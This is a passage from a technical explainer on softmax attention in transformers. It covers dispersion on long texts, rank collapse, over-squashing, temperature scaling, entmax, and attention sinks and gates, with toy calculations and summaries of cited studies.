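However, finding the direction does not guarantee good selection. Truong shows that for bounded $\beta$ and $\theta$, the weight on noise vanishes only if informative tokens vastly outnumber noise tokens, which is the reverse of the sparse setting that motivates the model. The sign also matters, because a query along $-\xi$ would give informative tokens less weight than noise tokens, raising the noise share in the table's first row from 27% to 73%. Truong's result about the weights assumes the positive sign, and the simulations report only the size of the alignment. Both papers also treat noise as independent from token to token. In a trained model, much of the interference would come from other features in superposition, which related words in a text often share.

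## What averaging over tokens discards

Even if a head learns exactly which directions to read, it can still lose information in its last step, which averages the values of all the tokens. The average has $d_h$ numbers however many tokens the head reads, which means many different texts produce the same output.

### Which token, how many and in what order

The toy head's output of 0.488 for "Cats red dog" is also its output for several other texts:

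| Text | Output | Difference that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Cats red dog | 0.488 | – |
| Cat red dogs | 0.488 | Which noun is plural |
| dog red Cats | 0.488 | The order of the words |
| Cats red dog Cats red dog | 0.488 | The number of words |

The two nouns have the same key, so they get the same weight whichever of them is plural. Repeating the whole text halves every weight, so each copy of "Cats" gets 0.244 and the two copies together contribute the same 0.488 as before. The average depends only on the proportions of different tokens, not on how many tokens there are. Without position encoding, it doesn't depend on their order either.

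Averaging in a wider head can also lose which properties belong to the same token. Suppose the value has two coordinates, one for plurals and one for capital letters. "Cats red dog" gives (0.488, 0.488), with both coordinates coming from "Cats". "cats red Dog" gives the same vector, with the first coordinate coming from "cats" and the second from "Dog", so a later layer can't tell from this output whether the capitalised word was the plural one. An earlier feed-forward network could prevent this by computing a third coordinate that is 1 only for capitalised plurals. Its average would be 0.488 for the first text and 0 for the second.

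Counting is harder to repair. Barbero and colleagues trace the difficulty to softmax, whose weights sum to 1 whatever the sequence length, and to position encodings that record only relative distance. A head can encode the length if one token differs from the rest. For example, if a start token has value 1, every other token has value 0 and all the scores are equal, the output for $n$ tokens is $1/n$. In bfloat16, however, 1/190 and 1/191 already round to the same number.

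Encoding position restores information about order, but it makes counting harder to learn. The right count is the same for every arrangement of the tokens, and ten different tokens have more than 3.6 million arrangements. Once the states depend on order, the model has to learn from examples that order doesn't affect the count.

### How thinly attention can spread

As a text grows, attention weight spreads over more tokens (dispersion), which makes the average less informative. If 1,000 more copies of "red" follow "Cats red dog", the weight on "Cats" falls from 0.488 to 0.019, even though no word's score changes.

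Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, derive a limit on every weight from the spread of the scores. Let $m$ be the lowest score, $M$ the highest and $\delta=M-m$ the difference. The numerator of a weight is at most $e^M$, and each of the $n$ terms in the denominator is at least $e^m$, so

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_r \exp(s_{ir})}\le\frac{e^{M}}{n\,e^{m}}=\frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

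The same reasoning with $m$ and $M$ exchanged shows that no weight falls below $e^{-\delta}/n$, so if $\delta$ stays fixed, every weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Some versions of softmax first divide the scores by a temperature $\theta$, which replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/\theta$. Ordinary attention uses $\theta = 1$.

To see how large $\delta$ is in practice, Veličković and colleagues ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through two of Google's Gemma models and recorded the spread in every head.

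| Measured spread $\delta$ | $e^\delta$ | Limit on any weight at 4,000 tokens | Length at which the limit is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.28 (smallest, Gemma 2B) | 9.8 | 0.0024 | 98 tokens |
| 5.69 (average, Gemma 2B) | 296 | 0.074 | about 3,000 tokens |
| 14.78 (largest, Gemma 2B) | 2.6 million | none | 26 million tokens |
| 32.74 (largest, Gemma 7B) | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | none | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens |

At 4,000 tokens, a head with the average spread can't give any one token more than about 7% of its weight. It could still give half its weight to 14 tokens if they scored at the top of the range and all the others at the bottom. For the head with the largest spread in Gemma 2B, the formula gives a limit above 100% until the text reaches 2.6 million tokens, so it doesn't restrict the weight on a single token at ordinary lengths. These spreads come from a single file, and the same heads could have wider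 spreads on another text.

The lemma applies to transformers because their attention scores have fixed bounds. A vocabulary has finitely many tokens, so the embeddings lie in a bounded region. A feed-forward network is continuous, so it maps a bounded region to a bounded region, and an attention layer only averages vectors from such a region. Queries, keys and their dot products therefore stay within limits that do not depend on the length of the text. Veličković and colleagues conclude that for any trained model and any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a length beyond which no head that attends to the whole text gives any token a weight above $\varepsilon$.

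The theorem rules out a fixed model that can single out one token at every length, however long it is trained. It does not show that dispersion harms a model at the lengths people use. A head can give 90% of its weight to one token among $n$ if its spread is at least $\ln(9(n-1))$, which is 10.5 for 4,000 tokens and 16.0 for a million. The required spread grows slowly, and some of Gemma's heads already exceed both figures.

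Training on short texts may also do little to teach a model to spread its scores widely. LayerNorm fixes the typical length of the states, so a wider spread requires larger query and key matrices. Veličković and colleagues suggest that once the attention weights are sharp enough for the training data, the gradient that would push the scores further apart may vanish.

In a small experiment, they trained a model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, then tested it on bigger sets drawn from the same distribution. Accuracy fell from 98.6% at 16 items to 81.3% at 256 and 12.4% at 16,384, while the attention weights spread out. This spreading is probably not the only cause of the drop, because a bigger set is also likely to contain more items close to the maximum, and the model sometimes gave one of these the highest score.

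### How repeated averaging makes tokens alike

The effect of averaging also builds up with depth. If every position averages over the same tokens with similar weights, the resulting vectors are more alike than the inputs were, and the next layer averages them again. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, showed that a network made only of attention layers quickly gives every token the same state. Researchers call this rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all identical has rank at most 1.

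Let $r_L$ measure how far the states after $L$ layers are from all being equal. For a network with $H$ heads per layer, no residual connections and no feed-forward networks, Dong and colleagues prove that

$$r_L\le\left(\frac{4BH}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)^{(3^L-1)/2} r_0^{\,3^L}$$

where $B$ limits the size of the QK and OV maps. If the factor in brackets is 1 and the initial difference is 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than $10^{-8}$ after three.

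The power of three comes from multiplying three deviations. Each state is the sum of a shared vector and its own deviation. The product of the destination's deviation and the shared vector adds the same amount to all of that destination's scores, so softmax cancels it. The product of the shared vector and a source's deviation is the same for every destination, so it gives every position the same weights and the same average. Only the product of two deviations makes the weights differ between positions. Averaging the values with these weights multiplies by a third deviation, so small differences between tokens become much smaller in each layer.

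The bound guarantees collapse only when the weights and the initial differences are small enough. Dong and colleagues found in experiments that attention-only networks collapse under a much wider range of conditions.

Ordinary transformers avoid this collapse mainly through their residual connections, which let information skip layers. Without them, everything in the final state would have passed through one head in each layer. With residual connections, one route skips every layer and delivers the embedding unchanged, and in a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, another 144 routes pass through exactly one head. Dong and colleagues suggest that these short routes prevent the collapse, but they prove only that for infinitely many parameter settings, the differences between tokens do not shrink at any depth. A simple example is a network whose value matrices are all zero, so that attention adds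 nothing. They leave open how much of the differences must survive in general.

Feed-forward networks slow the collapse because they can stretch small differences. The bound accounts for this by multiplying the factor in brackets by the most that a feed-forward network can stretch a difference. According to Dong and colleagues, layer normalisation does not slow the collapse. Their formula for it rescales each coordinate across all tokens, whereas language models rescale each token's vector separately, but neither operation can make identical states different.

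In rank collapse, the states at all positions of one text converge as depth grows, while in representational collapse, final states converge as length grows. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that rank collapse implies representational collapse, but not the reverse. The implication holds because if every state lies within $\Delta/2$ of the average state, any two states lie within $\Delta$ of each other.

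### How much one token can influence the last

Residual connections preserve each token's own state, but an earlier token can influence the prediction only through attention. If too little of its information gets through, the token loses its influence on the final state, which is called over-squashing. The term comes from research on graph neural networks, where information passes between linked nodes.

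In their 2024 paper, Barbero and colleagues measured influence by the derivative of the final state $y_n$ with respect to the embedding $x_i$ of an earlier token, which shows how much the final state changes when the embedding changes slightly. They derived the bound

$$\Big\|\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial x_i}\Big\|\le C\sum_{i\le k_1\le\dots\le k_{L-1}\le n}\bar a^{(L)}_{n,k_{L-1}}\cdots\,\bar a^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\,\bar a^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

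Each term in the sum is a path from token $i$ to the last token, with one step per layer. A step goes to a later position or stays in place, because the causal mask rules out backward steps. The factor $\bar a_{kj}$ for a step from $j$ to $k$ is the attention weight divided by a normalisation constant. If the step stays in place, the factor is larger by 1, because the residual connection also carries the state forward.

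The bound is larger for early tokens because more paths start from them. The table shows this for a three-layer model with five tokens. Every position divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see, and all constants are 1.

| Token | Paths to the last position | Sum over paths, with residual connections | Sum over paths, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2.64 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.58 | 0.21 |
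| 3 | 6 | 1.15 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.01 |

Without residual connections, the first token's share rises from 0.20 after one layer to 0.46 after two and 0.67 after three. The first token attends only to itself, so whatever weight reaches it stays there. Barbero and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about weights and normalisation, the final state depends only on the first token in the limit of infinitely many layers. Residual connections change the pattern most for the last token, which always has a direct path.

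The third column has a U shape, which resembles a known weakness of language models, that they retrieve information better from the start or the end of a long text than from the middle. Barbero and colleagues attribute the advantage of the start to the number of paths, and the advantage of the end to training, which rewards attention to recent tokens because these usually matter most for predicting the next one.

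Because the bound is an upper limit, a low value means that a token has little influence, but a high value means only that it could have a lot. The derivation also treats the attention weights as constants, although changing a token changes its key and therefore the weights, as when "the" replaced "dog" in the toy example.

The 2025 paper extends the bound to layers with $H$ heads by replacing the factor for each step with

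$$\bar a_{kj}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}a^{(h)}_{kj}+\frac{\mathbb{1}[k=j]}{H}$$

where the last term is $1/H$ for a step that stays in place and 0 otherwise. Each head's weights sum to 1, so the factors leading into one position add up to $H+1/H$. The total over all paths can grow rapidly with both heads and layers. Barbero and colleagues therefore also warn of the opposite danger, in which a small change to one token spreads to too many others, and they argue that attention sinks act as a brake on this mixing.

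### Sharpening softmax on long texts

The dispersion theorem assumes a fixed temperature, so one response is to change the temperature. Veličković and colleagues lower it according to how spread out the weights already are. Their method computes softmax once, measures the entropy of the weights, multiplies the scores by a number that depends on the entropy, and computes softmax again. This number is never less than 1, so the method never makes the weights flatter. For an entropy of 2 nats, which is the entropy of equal weights on about seven tokens, the scores roughly double. Setting the temperature to zero would put all the weight on the highest-scoring token, which may be the wrong one on a long input.

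They found the formula by fitting a curve to cases in which the largest item had not received the highest score. Applied to the trained max-finding model without any retraining, it raised accuracy by a few percentage points:

| Items in the set | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
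| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The gains are consistent but small, and sharpening can't help much when the wrong token has the highest score. The same formula did not work without retraining in Gemma 2B, which was tested on CLRS-Text, a benchmark where models carry out algorithms such as sorting. Numbers in CLRS-Text often span several tokens, so a head should not put all its weight on one token. After fine-tuning with adaptive temperature, the model did better than an ordinary fine-tuned version on nearly all of the 30 algorithms, though not on a few that use long inputs, such as Heapsort. Veličković and colleagues call the method ad hoc and say that their theorem still applies to it.

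A more common approach multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text. Multiplying by $\gamma\log n$ turns each exponential $e^{s}$ into $n^{\gamma s}$, so a score advantage counts for more in a longer text. Suppose one token scores 0.5 more than all the others:

| Multiplier | Weight on the best token, 1,000 tokens | Weight on the best token, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
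| $\log n$ | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| $3\log n$ | 0.969 | 0.999 |

The boundary lies at $\gamma=2$, where $\gamma$ times the advantage equals 1. Below it the weight disperses, and above it the weight concentrates.

*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of boundary, at $\gamma=1/(1-\rho)$, in a simplified attention layer without learned projections, where any two tokens have the same cosine similarity $\rho$. For $\rho=0.5$ and no residual connection, as $n$ grows, a smaller $\gamma$ makes all tokens identical after one layer, while a larger $\gamma$ makes each token attend only to itself, so the layer leaves the tokens unchanged. At the boundary, the similarity rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The paper also showed that the critical multiplier is still of order $\log n$ when the similarities vary within a fixed range. It presented this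 as justification for the scaling in Alibaba's Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending a model's context.

Other assumptions about the scores lead to other rules, however. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the right multiplier depends on how many competitors lie close to the best token. Let $N_n(t)$ be the number of tokens whose scores are within $t$ of the highest, including the best token itself. A multiplier $\beta$ reduces the weight of a competitor at distance $t$ by $e^{-\beta t}$, so it has to outpace the growth of $N_n(t)$. The critical scale is

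$$\Lambda_n=\sup_{t>0}\frac{\log N_n(t)}{t}$$

If the multiplier grows more slowly than $\Lambda_n$, the difference between the two largest weights vanishes. If it grows faster, all the weight goes to one token. When all $n-1$ competitors trail by the same fixed gap $\Delta$, the formula gives $\log n/\Delta$, which is the rule of Chen and colleagues. Random scores or random token positions give different answers:

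| Assumption | Critical multiplier grows like |
|---|---|
| All competitors trail by the same fixed gap | $\log n$ |
| Scores are independent Gaussian numbers | $\sqrt{\log n}$ |
| Tokens are random points in $d$ dimensions | $n^{2/(d-1)}$ |

The last rule comes from *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026). In its model, longer texts contain tokens closer to the query, so the multiplier has to grow as a power of $n$ to separate them. The exponent is tiny in high dimensions. With $d=128$, going from 1,000 tokens to a million raises the multiplier by about 12%, while $\log n$ doubles.

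Hayase and Karakida also tested the rules on real models, using multipliers of the form $(\log n)^{\xi}$. They ran Qwen-7B-Chat on books and mathematical texts beyond its training length of 8,192 tokens, and its predictions were best with $\xi$ between 2 and 2.5. They then trained a small GPT model that learned a separate multiplier for each position up to 1,024, and a $\xi$ of 0.4 or 0.5 fit those multipliers best. Neither test supports $\xi=1$, the value behind the $\log n$ rule. However, the second fit covers only positions 64 to 1,024, where $\log n$ grows from 4.2 to 6.9, and many curves look alike over such a narrow range.

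### Weights of exactly zero

Scaling makes small weights smaller, but softmax never produces a zero. Entmax replaces softmax with a function that does:

$$a_{ij}=\big[(\alpha-1)s_{ij}-\tau_i\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The brackets with a plus sign turn negative numbers into 0, and the threshold $\tau_i$ is set so that the weights sum to 1. The parameter $\alpha$ is greater than 1, and entmax approaches softmax as $\alpha$ approaches 1. With $\alpha=2$, the scores of 3, 0 and 3 in "Cats red dog" give a threshold of 2.5 and weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The output is 0.5, compared with 0.488 under softmax. If 1,000 more copies of "red" follow, the weights on "Cats" and "dog" stay at 0.5, but under softmax they would fall to 0.019.

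Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) prove in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that, under entmax, adding a token with a low enough score leaves all the other weights unchanged. Dispersion then depends on how many tokens score above the threshold, not on the length of the text. If only $s$ tokens have nonzero weight, the number of paths through $L$ layers also falls from order $n^L$ to order $s^L$, which could reduce over-squashing. But entmax does not guarantee that $s$ stays small. A thousand more nouns with a score of 3 would share the weight equally with "Cats", as under softmax.

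A fixed threshold rule can also exclude too many tokens, because the range of scores tends to widen as a text grows. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore added a multiplier, $\delta+\beta(\log n)^{\gamma}$, and called the result ASEntmax. Here $\delta$ is a constant (unrelated to the score spread), and each head computes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the token's state. A negative $\gamma$ lets a head become less selective in longer texts.

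Two experiments compared four kinds of attention. In the first, small models trained on 64-token inputs had to look up the value paired with a given key. In the second, language models with 420 million parameters, trained on 2,048-token texts, predicted the text of scientific papers and searched for a passkey hidden in a long text.

| Attention | Key lookup, 4,096 tokens | Key lookup, 65,536 tokens | Perplexity on arXiv papers, 16K tokens | Passkey found, 16K tokens |
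|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.8% | 3.0% | 12.71 | 0.8% |
| Softmax with $\log n$ scaling | 98.3% | 26.7% | 12.31 | 75.2% |
| Entmax | 92.7% | 9.3% | 10.07 | 1.2% |
| ASEntmax | 99.6% | 95.3% | 10.01 | 97.4% |

Plain entmax, which gives exact zeros but no scaling, predicted the papers much better than softmax did but found the passkey only slightly more often. Scaling alone raised the passkey result from 0.8% to 75.2%, and combining it with entmax did best. The ranking also depends on the task. When the small models had to copy 4,096 tokens, softmax with $\log n$ scaling succeeded 95.8% of the time and ASEntmax 86.6%. Every method failed to sort sequences eight times longer than those in training.

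Ordinary softmax still scored 97.8% on key lookup at 64 times the training length, so dispersion did little harm on that task. Position encoding probably helped. In all these models, half the heads had no position encoding and the other half used ALiBi, which lowers a score in proportion to distance. Vasylenko and colleagues report that this mixture worked best for every kind of attention they tried. ALiBi's penalty grows without limit as distance increases, so the scores in those heads have no fixed bounds and the dispersion theorem does not cover them. Those heads can keep their attention concentrated on nearby tokens at any length.

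Entmax still produces an average, so it also discards the number of tokens. "Cats red dog" gives 0.5 whether the text appears once or twice. Sigmoid attention computes each token's weight separately and does not force the weights to sum to 1, so its output would double for the repeated text. Sigmoid attention also avoids dispersion, but Veličković and colleagues note that it makes ranking tokens against one another substantially harder.

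## How a head selects nothing: attention sinks

Because softmax weights sum to one, an attention head can send a false signal when the text contains nothing relevant to it. Suppose three words that are not nouns, "these", "red" and "old", come before the toy head's verb. All three have a key of 0, so each gets a third of the weight. "These" is plural, so the head adds 0.333 to the verb's plural coordinate, although the text contains no plural noun. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that prevents such false signals by receiving much of the attention weight while contributing little to the output.

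### How a sink works as a gate

Many models place a special start token before every text. Suppose the toy model does too, and that its start token has a key of 0.5 and a value of 0. Suppose also that the verb's query is 6 instead of 3. Nouns then score 6, the start token scores 3 and other words score 0.

| Words before the verb | Weight on start token | Output without start token | Output with start token |
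|---|---|---|---|
| these, red, old | 0.870 | 0.333 | 0.043 |
| Cats, red, dog | 0.024 | 0.499 | 0.487 |

The start token takes most of the weight when there is no noun and very little when there is one.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, derive the general rule. They first separate the sink, here the first token, from the rest of the average:

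$$z_i=a_{i1}v_1+\sum_{j\ge 2}a_{ij}v_j$$

If $v_1$ is close to zero, the first term disappears. The remaining weights add up to $1-a_{i1}$. Dividing them by this total gives $\tilde a_{ij}$, the weights that the head would use if the first token were absent. The output is then

$$z_i\approx(1-a_{i1})\sum_{j\ge 2}\tilde a_{ij}v_j$$

The factor $1-a_{i1}$ acts as a gate on the whole output. In the table's first row, it is 0.130 and reduces 0.333 to 0.043. It can also be written with the sigmoid function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$:

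$$1-a_{i1}=\sigma\Big(\ln\sum_{j\ge 2}e^{s_{ij}}-s_{i1}\Big)$$

Softmax alone discards the overall level of the scores, but a sink preserves part of that information. Raising the scores of all the other tokens by the same amount shifts attention weight from the sink to them, so the output depends on how well those tokens match the query compared with the sink.

In a long text, dispersion can shift a head's attention from the start token to the other words, even when none of them is relevant. With 1,000 words that all score 0, the start token's weight falls from 0.870 to 0.020.

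### How streaming revealed sinks

A chatbot that runs for days cannot keep the keys and values of every token it has read. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested the simplest remedy, a sliding window that keeps only the most recent tokens in the KV cache, by running Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens.

| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
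|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent | 5,158.07 |
| First 4 and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

The plain window failed as soon as the first tokens left the cache. Replacing them with line breaks worked almost as well as keeping them, so their position matters more than their meaning. The gate formula explains the failure. If a sink has 95% of a head's weight, removing it multiplies every other weight by 20, so the head adds a full-sized output where it previously added almost nothing.

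Dropping the first tokens raised perplexity from 12.12 to 17.90 in Falcon-7B, but from 9.59 to 3,359.95 in Llama-2-7B. Keeping only one first token still left Llama-2-7B with a perplexity of 11.88, so it needed several. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because its training texts did not consistently begin with the same token. To test the idea, they trained a 160-million-parameter model with a learned sink token at the start of every training sample, and found that it needed no other first tokens.

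Sinks form at the start of a text because the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. A fixed start token has another advantage as a sink. It attends only to itself, so its state is the same in every text.

Keeping the sinks let several models run stably over 4 million tokens, but the models still could not use text that had left the window. Researchers had noticed similar attention patterns in BERT in 2019. In BERT, the sinks are often separator tokens, and in image models they are often patches of plain background. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 200 studies of sinks.

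### Sinks in Llama and Gemma

In their 2025 paper, Barbero and colleagues write that almost 80% of the attention in a typical Llama 3.1 405B prompt goes to the start token. Their detailed results instead report the share of heads whose average weight on the start token exceeds 0.8. This share was 46.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73.5% in the 70-billion model and 78.3% in the 405-billion model. For the largest model, this implies that the start token receives between 63% and 96% of all attention, which is consistent with the 80% figure.

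Researchers tested their claim that sinks limit the mixing of information between positions. They changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the states at other positions changed in each layer. When they repeated the test without the start token, the change spread much further and the heads' attention became smoother. Without a sink, the attention weight has to go to ordinary tokens, which pass on traces of the changed word.

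The test shows that the start token limits mixing in Gemma, but removing it may also have damaged the model in other ways. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with a fixed start token, and its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 when they removed the token. A similar model trained without a fixed start token formed a sink at whatever token came first and had a loss of 2.70.

One head in Gemma's first layer is an example of this gate. It attends strongly to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. The start token has the smallest value vector in the example and the apostrophe has the largest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

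### Null action, brake or store

There are three main accounts of what sinks do, and they lead to different predictions.

| Account | Role of the sink | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Null action | Lets a head add almost nothing | The sink's value is near zero, and setting it to zero changes little |
| Brake on mixing | Limits how far a change in one token spreads | Sinks grow stronger in larger models and with longer training texts |
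| Store | Collects information and hands it to other tokens | The sink's value is of ordinary size, and replacing it with one from another input does harm |

The first two accounts are compatible, because a head that adds nothing also mixes nothing. However, a null action requires the sink's value vector to be near zero, while a brake would work with any constant vector, since a vector that is the same in every text can't pass on the effect of a changed word. The third account cannot apply to a fixed start token in a language model, because the causal mask prevents that token from receiving information from the text. It could apply to sinks at later positions, or in models without a causal mask.

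Fu and colleagues measured the first token's value vector in several language models and found that its length was close to zero. Setting the vector to exactly zero barely affected performance, as the null-action account predicts.

A training experiment also supports that account. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained the same small model on a lookup task with two different objectives. The model put 31.6% of its attention on the first token when trained to predict every token, and 4.9% when trained to predict only the final answer. Predicting every token creates many positions where a head has nothing useful to read. However, the 31.6% is an average of three runs that ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, and neither version learned the task well.

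The evidence for the brake account is less specific. The Llama results fit the account's prediction about model size. Barbero and colleagues also trained models with about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks in those trained on 128-token texts, but many in those trained on longer texts. Both trends could also arise if larger models and longer texts produce more specialised heads that are seldom needed.

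In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested the null-action and store accounts in vision transformers, which process an image as patches and have no causal mask. They found two kinds of sink in the same model. Some, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every patch.

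They then changed the sinks' values and measured the effect on the final states of the patches. Setting the small values to zero made little difference, but replacing them with ordinary values was disruptive. For the larger sinks, setting the value to zero had a substantial effect, while replacing it with the same head's sink value from another image had a much smaller one. These heads therefore contribute to the final states, but their contribution is largely the same for every image, which is evidence against the idea that the sinks store information about the particular image.

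Sinks may matter less in image generators. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), researchers removed sinks from up to three layers of a trained model and generated images for 553 prompts. A score for how well the images matched the prompts changed by only about 0.001. The test did not cover removing sinks from every layer.

### A task that requires a sink

In March 2026, Ran-Milo, in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax attention needs a sink to solve one simple task. Each input has a start token, a trigger token at a random position $t$, and ordinary tokens everywhere else. One coordinate marks the start token, another the trigger and a third the ordinary tokens. The remaining coordinates hold random content, except in the start token, where they are zero. The model must output zero everywhere except at the trigger, where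 it must output the average of the tokens so far, leaving out the start token:

$$y_t=\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{k=2}^{t}x_k,\qquad y_i=0\ \text{ for } i\neq t$$

The apostrophe head in Gemma behaves in a similar way, since it acts only when a particular token appears.

For a single attention layer, the theorem says that for any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero there is an error level $\eta$ above zero with the following property. If the model's worst-case error is at most $\eta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

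$$a_{i1}\ge 1-\varepsilon \quad\text{for every position } i\neq t$$

A nearly perfect model must therefore put nearly all its weight on the start token whenever it has to output zero.

At position 1, the head can attend only to the start token and must output zero, so the start token's value has to be close to zero. The proof then assumes, for contradiction, that the head keeps some weight on ordinary tokens at a later position where it must also output zero. The value matrix would have to map those tokens close to zero too. Ran-Milo takes two such tokens that differ in one content coordinate and places each in turn between the start token and the trigger, so the correct averages at the trigger differ. But the start token and the ordinary token both have values near zero, so the model's two outputs can differ only along the direction of the trigger's own value. With at least two content coordinates,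 Ran-Milo can choose the tokens so that the difference between the correct averages does not lie along that direction. The model must therefore be wrong on at least one of the two inputs.

ReLU attention can solve the same task without a sink. It sets negative scores to zero and does not make the weights sum to one:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\max(0,s_{ij})}{i-1}$$

In Ran-Milo's construction, the query equals the trigger coordinate, and the key is 1 for every token except the start token. At the trigger, every score except the start token's is 1, so the head computes the correct average. Everywhere else, the query is 0, so the output is 0. Dividing by $i-1$ provides the token count needed for the average, which ReLU attention would otherwise lack.

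The result also holds for other ways of computing weights, as long as their sum stays above a fixed positive number and an extra token never raises the weight of an existing one. Entmax meets both conditions, so a sink is still necessary on this task even though entmax can set weights to exactly zero.

For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. It covers models made only of attention layers, with one head per layer and no residual connections, so it does not rule out two heads that cancel each other's outputs. It also sets no threshold for how small the error must be before a sink becomes necessary, so a model that solves the task only roughly might not need one. In experiments on 16-token sequences with residual connections and several heads, softmax models formed sinks in some or all of their heads, while ReLU models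 formed none.

### Output gates

A model can have an explicit gate instead of a sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's average by numbers between 0 and 1, which they compute from the state at the destination:

$$z_i'=z_i\odot\sigma(W_g x_i)$$

An output gate lets a head output almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are. In experiments, the gate reduced the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. It also lowered the perplexity of a 15-billion-parameter model from 6.026 to 5.761. Alibaba has since used output gates in its Qwen3-Next model.

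The improvement does not prove that sinks were harming the model, because the gate also adds a nonlinear step in the middle of the low-rank OV map, as Qiu and colleagues point out. A gate on the values alone lowered perplexity to 5.820 even though the first token still received 29.7% of the attention, so most of the gain did not depend on removing the sink.

Fesser and colleagues found that gating can replace one kind of sink with another. In a vision transformer, gating eliminated the sinks with small values but raised the number of sinks with ordinary-sized values from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, still rose slightly, from 60.2% to 61.0%.

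Removing the sink does not make every head active. Fu and colleagues found many heads whose gates are mostly closed in Llama 3.1 8B, which has sinks, and in Qwen3-Next, which has explicit gates.

### Massive activations

In models with sinks, a few coordinates of the residual stream are often thousands of times larger than the rest, typically at the sink token. These massive activations can help create a sink because they dominate the normalised state. For example, RMSNorm turns (1000, 1, 2, 3) into about (2, 0.002, 0.004, 0.006), and the result would be almost the same for any other small values of the last three coordinates. A key matrix can give this direction a high attention score, and a value matrix can map it close to zero.

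Massive activations make it harder to store states in low precision. If evenly spaced 8-bit numbers cover a range from −1,053 to 1,053, they are about 8 apart, so most ordinary coordinates round to zero.

Experiments by Qiu and colleagues show that attention sinks and massive activations do not always disappear together. Rizwan and colleagues reprint the figures for attention and activations.

| Gate | Attention on first token | Average largest activation | Perplexity |
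|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On each head's output, separate for each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On each head's output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |

The gate on the values removed most of the massive activations but left a strong sink. Gates that did not depend on the input left 36.4% of attention on the first token. This fits the null-action account, because a head needs to shut off in some places and not others, and a gate that ignores the input cannot make that distinction.

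### Changing softmax itself

Softpick, a modified softmax, subtracts 1 from each exponential and sets negative results to zero. A token with a score of 0 or less therefore gets no weight, and if every token scores 0 or less, the head outputs nothing. *Softpick* (2025) reports that models trained this way have no massive activations before the last layer. In a 340-million-parameter model, the kurtosis of the hidden states, which measures how extreme the largest values are, fell from 33,510 to 340. Activations in the last layer remained as large as with softmax, probably because that layer has to produce scores for the vocabulary.

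Another option is to keep softmax and add a constant to its denominator:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}$$

The constant acts like an extra token with a score of $b$ and a value of exactly zero. In the toy example, $b=3$ gives the same outputs as the start token, 0.043 and 0.487.

Xiao and colleagues tested $b=0$, which adds 1 to the denominator, but their model still depended on its first tokens. With a plain sliding window, its perplexity was 29,214, compared with 27.87 for an ordinary model. Keeping the first four tokens in the cache lowered it to 18.01. A likely reason is that a score of 0 is too low to receive much of the weight in a long text. For the added 1 to receive 90% of the weight alongside 1,024 tokens with equal scores, each token would have to score below −9.1.

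OpenAI's GPT-OSS models learn $b$ during training, and Fu and colleagues found no sink at the first token in them. They argue that this leaves the head freer to distinguish relevant tokens. In their two-dimensional plot, queries in ordinary models cluster around the first token's key and other keys are far from it, while queries and keys in GPT-OSS are more spread out. The plot is only weak evidence for their argument because it reduces high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions.

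### Very long contexts

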